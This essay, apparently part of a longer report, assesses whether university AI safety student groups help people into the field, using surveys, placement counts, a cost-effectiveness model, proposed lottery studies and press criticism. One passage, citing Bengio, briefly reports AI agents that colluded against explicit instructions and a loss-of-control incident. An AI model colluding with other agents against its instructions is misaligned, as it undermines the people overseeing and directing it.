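People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have another reason not to worry about groups closing. If human researchers will soon have little to contribute, a group that quickly helps three people into good jobs may do more than one that lasts a decade. *The Short Timelines Strategy* takes that possibility seriously but still recommends a handover. New students arrive every year, the forecasts may be wrong, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a group that has closed.

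Penn went three semesters without an AI safety student group. A club that accepted as many people each semester as UBC's did in its first term would have taken in nearly 100 over that time. Founders have no duty to turn down a good job offer for the sake of future members, but handing over a group takes far less time than running it. Founders who can't find a successor could leave the accounts and notes with the campus EA chapter or with Kairos.

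## Surveys and placement counts on members' careers

Many people who work on AI safety credit a university group with helping them into the field, and the better-documented groups can name members who found jobs in it. It is unclear how many of these people would have entered the field without a group, because none of the figures compares members with similar students who had no group to join. Most of the figures come from funders, organisers and programme staff, who were usually reporting on their own work.

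### The 2023 survey

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. Asya Bergal, whose team ran the surveys, published some of the 2023 results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). In one part of the survey, respondents named their four most important influences without choosing from a list. Of 329 people, 82 named a university group, which was the most common answer.

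| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online reading course from Cambridge | 5 | 2% |

The ranking slightly favours university groups because it counts them all as one item, while 80,000 Hours is a single organisation. The item also includes EA groups, which probably account for most of the 82. The answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, and the first AI safety groups separate from EA only started in 2022. Bergal warns against treating the results as current and thinks newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly.

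A larger problem is that Open Philanthropy chose many of the respondents because they had already entered the field. The survey can therefore show how many of them had been in a group, but it cannot show what share of all group members entered the field. Nobody knows how many serious members the groups had in those years. If there were 2,000, the 82 would be about 4% of them, and if there were 20,000, about 0.4%.

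Open Philanthropy was also assessing its own grants. It found some respondents through organisations that recruit and train people for the field, and those organisations' contacts are more likely than most to credit such work. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought funded programmes to mind, and 60% named at least one that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal acknowledges these problems and says the team tries to correct for some of them when it uses the data, but the published table gives the uncorrected answers. The post is also partly meant to recruit people for this kind of work, on which the team spent more than $150 million in 2025.

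Bergal couldn't publish the survey's written answers, so she asked some people she considered successful to tell their stories. Three had been involved with AI safety at Harvard. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, thinks that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". Gabriel Wu, who led the group before joining OpenAI, says its members kept reminding him to apply for things. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had only a vague wish to work on AI until he met people at Harvard who already did.

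Kaufman and Nadeau were already worried about advanced AI before university. In their cases the group seems to have turned an existing concern into a career, which is valuable but different from persuading someone who had never thought about the issue. Bergal picked these examples, so we can't tell from them how common such stories are.

### From applicant to engaged member at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published figures for two academic years that can be used to follow students from application onward. Yixiong and Parv report that in 2024–25 the group received more than 160 applications and ran 16 fellowship cohorts of six to eight people, or 96 to 128 places in total. They estimate that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, which is at most about 25 people.

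They also estimate that more than 90% of organisers and engaged members were once fellows. This means hardly any of them joined by another route, which is unsurprising if the fellowship is the normal way in. Like the 2023 survey, the estimate covers only people who stayed, so it doesn't show what share of fellows stay.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 160 | 359 |
| Fellowship places | 96 to 128 | About 169 |
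| Engaged or active members | At most about 25 from the year's fellows | 50 to 100 in total |
| Members placed in paid fellowships or full-time posts | Not published | More than 15 |

Most of the growth in places came from the new policy fellowship. The technical fellowship accepted about 126 people in 2025–26, roughly as many as the year before. The 359 applications may include some people twice, since a student could apply in both semesters or to both courses.

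Fifteen placements would be about 9% of that year's fellows, but this percentage is misleading because some of the people who found posts had taken the fellowship in earlier years, and many of the new fellows won't look for work until they graduate. About one in six fellowship places also went to non-students, some of whom may already have had relevant jobs. Tracking everyone who started in the same semester for several years would give a better figure.

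Recruits also came from an AI safety track that Yixiong and Parv organised at the university's main AI hackathon. About half of those who submitted a project went on to take the fellowship or become engaged members. That is a high rate, although people who choose such a track and finish a project are probably already interested in AI safety.

### Where Georgia Tech's members went

For 2025–26, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative lists members' placements in research fellowships at MATS, Astra, ERA, Pivotal and Anthropic, and in policy posts or fellowships at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Horizon, the American Enterprise Institute and the Georgia House of Representatives. Members also went to the evaluation organisation METR and to an alignment team at Meta, and at least one received a grant from Coefficient Giving.

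The organisers don't say how many people went to each. Many of these positions last only a few months, so they may be a step towards a career or a brief trial of one. The list also includes "many SPAR streams", which are part-time research projects, and it's unclear whether any count towards the 15. One person can appear on the list twice, as Parv Mahajan did by completing the Astra fellowship before joining METR.

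The organisers credit three habits: identifying promising fellows and giving them a lot of time, holding more one-to-one meetings, and being professional. By professional they mean that events start on time, food arrives when promised and public materials have no typos. They argue that students who could have prestigious conventional careers will judge a club's claims partly by how well the club is run.

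One of their examples is Glenn, who met two organisers to discuss his research and kept talking to them afterwards. He has since reached the extension phase of MATS and is starting an organisation that will study which training data gives a language model its persona. Glenn was already doing research when they met, so the organisers may have helped him choose a direction, or they may only have noticed him early.

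It is hard to tell whether these habits caused the high number of placements in 2025–26. The group had run many of the same activities the year before, and the organisers describe the result as an outlier. Some members had also had longer to prepare, and outside programmes were offering more places. If placements fall next year while the habits stay the same, the habits will seem a less likely cause.

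### Papers at MIT and career plans at UBC

MIT AI Alignment credits 43 papers to its members and alumni. Papers are easier to check than career plans, but the group gives no starting date for the count and no rule for which papers qualify. The total could include papers that alumni wrote at companies years after leaving. It could also include papers by people who were already experienced researchers when they joined, since the group accepts earlier safety research in place of its introductory course. The count shows that capable researchers belong to the group, but not how many became researchers there.

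MIT AI Alignment also names places where members and alumni have worked, including OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It does not say how many have worked at any of them.

Lucy and Josh, the founders of the University of British Columbia (UBC) group in Canada, are more cautious. They asked participants in their technical course about plans for a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average answer on a five-point scale rose from 3.41 at the first session to 3.69 at the last, while the median stayed at 3.5. They published these results, although Josh had hoped for a much bigger change.

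Even that small rise may not reflect any change of mind, because the number of answers fell from 22 to 16. If the 16 had all answered the first time and the missing six had started at about 2.7, the average would have risen to 3.69 without anyone changing their answer. It would be natural for the least committed people to stop coming. The forms were anonymous, so the organisers couldn't compare each person's two answers, but they could have done so if each person had written the same made-up code word on both forms.

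Josh suggests the change was small partly because jobs in the field are scarce and competitive, and because UBC had few professors interested in AI safety and no well-known alumni to serve as examples. Some students also face money worries or family expectations. These obstacles could stop even a convinced student from changing careers, so the course may have taught its subject well despite its weak effect on students' plans.

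The group had hoped that, within two years, at least four people would be working on AI safety because of it. About seven former participants now work in the field, but the founders can't tell how many of them do so because of the group. Lucy met one promising recruit by chance at a dance class. He already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience, and after attending the group's events he won places at MATS and on Anthropic's fellowship. A placement count would include him as a success, but he might well have applied without the group.

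Lucy and Josh, the group's founders, conclude that organising doesn't reliably change students' plans. They still recommend it to people new to the field, partly because organising introduced the two of them to researchers and programmes elsewhere. Their careers may be among the group's clearest results, since both have moved on to AI safety work.

### Missing replies and shared credit

People who have done well are more likely to answer an alumni survey, so estimates of a programme's effect can depend heavily on what is assumed about those who don't answer. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside study of a research programme, gives a preferred estimate that 7.9% of the 249 participants became safety researchers because of the camp. The figure falls to 1.6%, or four people, if none of those who ignored the survey did.

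Most respondents to MATS's 2025 alumni survey worked for AI safety organisations. However, MATS (2026) warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and therefore treats the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieved. Student groups would do well to describe their placement counts the same way.

In 2026 Kairos used an AI agent to search for people who had taken part in its programmes, rather than relying on survey replies, and staff checked the results by hand. They found about 80 who had since taken full-time jobs at what Kairos considers core AI safety organisations. The total covers SPAR and other programmes as well as support for student organisers, so it isn't a count of careers that began in student groups.

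Like EffiSciences in France, Kairos had to estimate how many of these careers it was responsible for. It believes its programmes were the main cause in a large fraction of cases, partly because many of the 80 had been through no other organisation's AI safety programmes. That helps to rule out some other explanations, but a student who wanted to work in the field all along might also have joined only one programme.

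The totals can't be added together. A Georgia Tech organiser who has a Kairos mentor, then goes to MATS and gets a job, could appear in the records of the Georgia Tech group, Kairos and MATS. Each may have helped, but the field has gained at most one person. Bergal's survey has a similar limit, because each respondent could name four influences and the table doesn't divide the credit among them.

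### The Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published in July 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compared the estimated value of a student group with that of research stipends for undergraduates, a summer course and a fellowship for high school students. The student group was hypothetical, based on those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and had a budget of $350,000. Most real groups spend a small fraction of that, so the result is of little use in judging them.

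The model measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a full year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at their most productive. The scientist must also work on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The expected value of each participant is:

*scientist-equivalence × ability × the total, over 60 years, of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)*

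"Scientist-equivalence" covers both the chance of becoming a researcher and the type of researcher. A professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of one. The programme's benefit is the difference between the model's totals with and without it.

The nonprofit gives a simplified example in which a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and would work for 58 years after graduating. Without the programme, they would do research irrelevant to safety. The programme therefore yields 1.16 research years per student (0.02 × 58), or 11.6 in total, which is 58 research years per million dollars.

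For the student group, the nonprofit added more realistic assumptions one at a time. The estimate began at 180 research years and fell to 170 after allowing for the different jobs people might get. It rose to 980 after adjusting for people's ability and the relevance of their research, then fell to 50 after allowing for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the discount on later work.

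| Programme | Research years per $1 million | Research years gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| One very able scientist for a year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| Summer course | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| High school fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9,000,000 |

In the model, the group scored slightly lower than paying a very able scientist directly. It did well mainly because it reached many people for the money and some were PhD students, who would start useful research soon. Starting soon mattered because the model discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, which makes work done five years later worth about a third as much as work done now, and work done ten years later about a tenth. The group ranked first among the student programmes with a very high discount rate and tied for last with a very low one.

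The Center for AI Safety called the inputs to its model first-pass guesses, many of which its staff had filled in after only brief thought. Reasonable differences of opinion about which research is relevant could change the result a thousandfold. A reader asked which inputs came from programme data and which from the staff's own views, and got no published answer. The model covered only technical research, so it assigned no value to members who went into policy.

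The model is now mostly of historical interest because it assumed that students might do useful research for decades, while many organisers now plan for AI to take over much of that work within a few years. Unlike placement counts, it included estimates of what participants would have done without the programme, but these were guesses because nobody had measured it.

### Placements that would have happened anyway

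If 15 of a group's members find posts in a year, the group can truthfully report 15 placements in its retrospective, even if some of those members would have found similar posts without it. Suppose the group spent $60,000 that year. If three of the 15 would have found similar posts anyway, the group caused 12 placements at a cost of $5,000 each. If 12 would have, it caused three at $20,000 each.

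The group might still have helped the other 12 enter the field sooner. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that knowing people at Oxford who thought about AI safety may have made her seriously interested about six months earlier. If 12 people each start work six months early, the field gains six years of work. Three extra people add nine years if they each work for three, and 30 if they each work for ten. Speeding people up therefore matters more, relative to finding new ones, if human researchers have little time left to contribute.

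Places are also limited. MATS says it received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. If a Georgia Tech student takes one of those places, another applicant misses out, so the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute. The gain is larger if programmes expand when they find more good applicants, or if the student is much better than the person who would otherwise have taken the place.

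Some evidence suggests that many successful members of Georgia Tech's group were already heading towards AI safety. The group says almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship had shown an early interest in the field. In a 2025 discussion, its organisers estimated that fewer than 5% of their new undergraduate research volunteers had no previous exposure to technical research. Most of these volunteers might have become researchers anyway, though perhaps in a different field.

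Early interest doesn't guarantee a career, however. Nadeau was interested before Harvard but didn't know that anyone worked on the problem. A reader of Georgia Tech's retrospective wrote that the group had played a substantial part in introducing them to AI risk, which they now work on full-time. Such accounts are useful, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. The real number for Georgia Tech could be anywhere from about three to about 12.

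### Possible harms

Placement counts also leave out any damage a group does. Bergal writes that recruiting and training people could backfire if organisers misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, an EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed amid fraud, as an example of serious harm in the record of groups concerned with catastrophic risks.

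She replies that the benefits have probably been much larger than the harms, and that thoughtful people who know the field well will usually do good. She also argues that someone can object to one kind of recruitment and still support another. She calls this a best guess and doesn't argue it in detail. The 2023 survey can't settle the matter, because students whom a clumsy organiser put off AI safety are unlikely to have answered it.

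One reader of the post raised a larger objection, arguing that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably done more harm than good if that is counted among their effects. Bergal answered that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them for the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She thinks that without this movement the world would face the same dangers with less understanding of them. Because AI now attracts so much money and interest, she expects any further effect on the pace of AI development to be small. The same disagreement affects how far a job at an AI company counts as a success.

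Another reader worried about the careers people give up. Someone with ten years' experience in public health may do more good by staying there than by starting again in AI safety. The same concern applies to students, although they usually have less experience to leave behind. A full account of a group's effect would subtract the value of what its members would otherwise have done.

### A study that could settle the question

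Many other AI safety programmes also lack this evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit by an evaluation specialist who was new to the field, examined 17 programmes, including Pathfinder, SPAR and Cambridge's MARS. None published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants.

The easiest improvement would be to look up the careers of rejected applicants. Georgia Tech turned away about 164 in autumn 2025 alone. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. They could find most of the outcomes in public career profiles, and Kairos has already used a similar search to find its own successful participants. But organisers' ratings may reflect real differences between the two groups, so the comparison would probably make the course look somewhat more effective than it is.

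A lottery would be more reliable. Organisers could accept their strongest applicants as usual, reject those who clearly don't suit the course, and draw lots for the remaining places among the borderline cases. On average, the winners and losers would be equally keen and able at the start. Organisers should tell applicants about the lottery before they apply.

One group is too small for such a study. If 10% of the winners eventually worked in AI safety, compared with 5% of the losers, a study would need about 430 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Recruiting that many at Georgia Tech alone could take a decade or more, but 40 groups with 22 borderline applicants each could supply enough people in a single term. Kairos works with enough groups to organise this.

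The researchers should publish their definition of working in AI safety before looking at any results. They could record each person's job after one, three and five years, without knowing who had won a place. They should also ask applicants about their plans at the start, to distinguish people the course persuaded from people it helped to do what they already planned. Some applicants who missed out would attend the group's talks or take an online course instead, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of having a group compared with having none.

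A lottery among borderline applicants would also miss the exceptional students who may account for most of a group's value. To include them, researchers would have to compare whole universities. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative lists 36 American universities where it wants to start groups. It could approach a randomly chosen half first, then count how many students from each half enter the field over the next few years. With so few universities, one unusually successful group could distort the result, so this comparison would work best alongside the lottery.

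## Press reports and outside criticism

Journalists, academics and at least one participant have described AI safety student groups that they did not run or fund. They have produced fewer accounts than the organisers have. Much of the criticism is about the AI safety field as a whole, so some of it does not apply well to student groups.

### The Washington Post at Stanford

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a long article on AI safety at Stanford and other elite universities. The Anchorage Daily News also carried it. The article quotes Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine who taught a class on human extinction with Edwards. It also quotes two critics from outside Stanford and a spokesman for Open Philanthropy. Mukobi is the only student organiser quoted, although the article reports groups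 on about 20 campuses.

Undergraduate leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year in pay from Open Philanthropy, $14,500 for health insurance and $100,000 for their group's expenses. Under the funder's later terms, $80,000 was near the top of the range for a full-time organiser in the US, while an undergraduate working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would have earned about $9,500 to $12,000. The article also says that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on AI risk, but that total includes think tanks, prizes and research grants as well as student clubs.

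In September 2022, Mukobi emailed Stanford students an invitation to a seminar that counted for course credit, and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. He wrote that AI could end disease and poverty or cause human extinction. When Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter the following March calling for a pause in AI development, Mukobi sent another email with links to recent warnings. By July, 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions. Soon afterwards, Mukobi claimed that the group had more than 100 "core members", which seems high unless nearly everyone who finished a course became one.

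Edwards was uneasy about how the students learned. He liked the clear writing on the movement's online forums, where authors revise their posts in response to comments, but thought this bypassed expert review and created "a kind of alternate universe". He also doubted that AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, because too many humans would remain in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. His view now looks overconfident. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) describes AI agents that colluded against explicit instructions, and a recent loss of control that led the UN Security Council to ask Bengio for a briefing. These incidents make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, though they were far less serious than extinction.

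Luby was more sympathetic and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. Even Edwards thought ChatGPT had shown that there should be room to study AI safety. He noted with approval that Stanford's computer science department was about to offer its own alignment class, taught by a postdoctoral fellow instead of students.

### Criticism aimed at effective altruism

The Post spends several paragraphs on the troubles of EA, including the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's habit of recruiting at elite colleges, and a racist email that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the 1990s. Stanford AI Alignment stopped giving away Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* when the email surfaced in January 2023. Mukobi blamed Bostrom and not the movement. He said he understood the concern when told that some people found the movement cultish.

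Little of this is evidence against a group that teaches people about alignment, but the two movements share money, books and teaching materials. Mukobi's recruiting email was open about extinction but didn't mention EA or longtermism, in keeping with *The Tree of Life*, his plan for the group. A student might reasonably want to know who funds the group, and the email could easily have included a sentence about that.

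Some complaints apply only to EA chapters, such as the feeling at Stanford's chapter that AI had crowded out other causes. A separate AI group would not be expected to work on other causes such as malaria.

### A weekend with the MIT and Harvard groups

*Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) is a first-hand account by a student from Carnegie Mellon's AI safety group of a workshop that the MIT and Harvard groups held over a weekend in late March 2026. The student wrote down their opinions on the flight to Boston, though they later thought the notes sounded more extreme than they had felt. The student was hostile to AI companies, suspected that the companies exaggerated the race with China to escape regulation, and thought nobody should drop out of university out of fear of the next five years.

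On the first evening, Ross Nordby of Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under different conditions, such as different kinds of regulation. That night the student wrote that perhaps working at OpenAI "isn't inherently wrong", given good intentions. The next day's speakers came from companies, nonprofits and groups that recruit for the field, with only one from a university. Many expected superintelligence within two to six years, and several warned that AI might automate research even sooner. The student talked to people from ten in the morning until five the next morning.

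The student, edwardf8, came away from the weekend thinking there were good reasons to expect AI to automate research soon, and better understood why people join the companies. But the student still planned to go to graduate school and still wanted strict regulation. edwardf8 was surprised that many of the researchers agreed about regulation. On the bus back, the student had argued with other participants about academia and short timelines. For a couple of days afterwards the student felt oddly alone, and learned that others who had been to such workshops had felt the same.

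This is one person's account, and someone who found the weekend dull would be less likely to write about it at length, but it suggests how the workshops persuade people. Participants spend two days among friendly, capable people who mostly share certain assumptions, and a student who disagrees has to defend an ordinary plan like doing a PhD. Participants argued openly, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation of being a cult, but more academics among the speakers would have made the argument more balanced.

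### Student newspapers and the autumn of 2026

AI clubs of all kinds were growing by 2025. In autumn that year, the Yale Daily News reported that Yale's general AI association had about 400 people on its mailing list and 100 active members, after a period of low membership. The policy group had more than 200 subscribers.

Landymore reported in *AGI In the Sky* that an MIT student told Forbes she had left university because she was afraid artificial general intelligence might kill her before she could graduate. Landymore added that experts didn't think such a system was close. The account doesn't connect her decision with a student group, so it isn't evidence that groups frighten people into dropping out. Organisers who discuss extinction with 19-year-olds should still expect some of them to be badly frightened.

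Public attention rose sharply on 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes a surge of interest over the next few days as company chief executives called for a slowdown. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes old worries that had "exploded into the global consciousness".

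The timing was very good for student groups, since many American ones recruit in September. No group seems to have published its application figures for that term, so it is unclear whether they gained members. Membership may also be a poor measure of interest. Yale's alignment group was already rejecting applicants a year earlier, so extra interest there would mostly have led to more rejections unless the organisers found more facilitators.

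In *Stop sending us emails about your new AI thing* (2026), published in the student newspaper The Daily Princetonian on 18 September, a columnist granted that possible human extinction justified some concern but complained that discussions of AI were filling Princeton's inboxes. The complaint was about AI in general, so the safety group may have sent few of the emails. At Stanford, Coxon drew about 200 people in November to an event sponsored by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to Grayson's student newspaper article *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (2026). The chair of computer science asked questions from the audience. Student groups may have less need to raise awareness, and more reason to concentrate on teaching, when a large institute and a department chair are already engaged with the subject.

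### Do donors decide what students worry about?

Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, told the Post that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures for swapping ideas, and that student leaders had a glut of resources from donor-funded organisations. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the online AI publication Transformer, similarly argues that across the whole field the same few donors pay for research and training, funders and researchers work in the same buildings and date one another, and a small set of ideas can come to dominate. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

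One of its examples concerns mechanistic interpretability, a subject that students study a great deal. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complain that eager newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. The Harvard and MIT fellows who named interpretability as their favourite topic in 2022 may simply have found it interesting, but it had already been chosen for their syllabus.

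The charge of donor influence is more convincing about which research and careers seem worthwhile than about why the groups exist. Donors probably have less effect on whether students worry about AI at all, and the first groups began before Open Philanthropy announced its fellowship for organisers. Edwards and Luby took more than $1.5 million from the same funder to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Edwards continued to disagree with the funder's priorities in a national newspaper. However, a first-year student who relies on a group for friends and job leads is less free to disagree than an established academic.

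The complaint about peer review applies less to student groups. Conferences or their workshops have accepted papers from Oxford's Labs teams and Penn's group, so outside reviewers have assessed at least some of the research. The forum posts that students read in their courses often haven't been reviewed this way.

### Present harms and distant ones

Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on ethical AI, told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". Gebru and other AI ethicists say that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as racist mortgage algorithms and models trained on artists' work without payment, and from calls to remedy them.

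Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that algorithmic racism deserves a strong response, but comes from the same basic problem as the larger risks, which is that AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. Levine added that the larger risks had received too little attention because people thought them speculative, as had happened with pandemics before 2020. The argument about a shared cause applies to only some of the examples. A mortgage model may discriminate by accident, but a company that trains on artists' work without paying does so on purpose, and better alignment wouldn't stop it.

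AI ethics groups can form and recruit students on campuses that have AI safety groups. At Yale, the long-term risk group and the policy group, which also covers ethics, both filled their fellowships in autumn 2025. Stanford Critical AI, a group of students, researchers and faculty who study how AI affects power, ethics and governance, started in March 2026 with a grant from a university ethics centre. These examples don't rule out competition, because they don't show how many students or how much money ethics groups would have had without AI safety groups on campus. No ethics group is known to have received grants close in size to those given to the Harvard and MIT safety groups.

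Some critics think the safety movement would benefit from taking up present harms. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people who worry about jobs, surveillance and children could become allies, and cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. In the same article, the commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that took up every concern would end up dropping the one that ought to be central. Something like this happened on a small scale at UBC and George Washington University, where members focused mostly on subjects other than catastrophe.

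### Who joins

The same article describes the field as small and socially uniform. The crowd at a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race was mostly men and nearly all white, and few women hold technical roles in AI safety. Insularity was also one of the two main complaints in a survey of 17 prominent people in AI safety about the community's mistakes.

It is harder to tell how far this describes the student groups, since none of those in the earlier sections seems to have published figures on members' sex, race or family income, and a street protest is poor evidence of who belongs to them. Some groups, such as Harvard's, draw members from a fairly broad range of subjects. The Carnegie Mellon student found a good balance of backgrounds at the March workshop, but this was a balance of undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, most of whom already cared about AI safety.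 The groups have spread well beyond famous universities, though funding has spread less.

Transformer cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If a group advertises mainly to computer science students and few women apply, it is missing many of the people most likely to care. An optional question about gender on the application form would give organisers a first estimate, within one term, of how many women apply.

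### Jobs at AI companies

The Post reports that Open Philanthropy set out after 2016 to build a pipeline of young people who would enter leading AI companies and push for change from within. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to a co-founder of Anthropic. Critics can fairly ask whether the plan has worked.

The most prominent doubts now come from people who share the students' fears. In October 2026 Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the companies that build the most advanced AI. He argued that safety teams there don't slow the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the companies' usual defences, that America must develop the technology before China does and that each company is the only one that would use it morally. A month later, more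 than 1,000 people had signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which employs Hiscott and Hendrycks, organised the statement.

Bengio concedes that staff have far more information and resources than the public, and says he doesn't judge those who stay. He has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and says it needs people. This doesn't make him wrong, but students have reason to ask whether LawZero and similar organisations have enough jobs for everyone who takes his advice.

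People at the MIT and Harvard workshop argued the opposite. Many who saw AI as an existential threat thought they could do the most about it at the companies. Eric Gan of Redwood Research advised edwardf8 to criticise companies without condemning the people who work for them. The usual practical argument for working at a company is access to the best models, though some company employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who vetted papers, mostly for how they would look. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper approved would avoid the subject.

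Both sides are guessing whether the companies would slow down if safety-minded staff left, or carry on with people who care less. Coxon's resignation gives each side some support, since it drew worldwide attention to the risks, but did so because he had worked inside one of the companies. He told students at Stanford that they had about a year to contribute anything at the frontier companies before AI took over improving itself, and that afterwards "it's all politics for all of us".

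The case for working inside an AI company seems weaker for new graduates than for senior staff. A newcomer has no say over when a model ships, and may never gain any if AI takes over much of the research within a few years. A job testing models for dangerous abilities could still be worth taking, especially for someone willing to resign publicly. A job that mostly involves making products more reliable is harder to justify on safety grounds.

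Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative and MIT's group both list Anthropic among the places their members have gone. Most of the other employers they name are nonprofits, government bodies or policy organisations, so the charge that student groups mainly supply staff to AI companies looks exaggerated. Outsiders cannot check this without a count for each employer. If the groups published a separate count of members working at AI companies, with a line on what each person does there, students and critics could judge for themselves.
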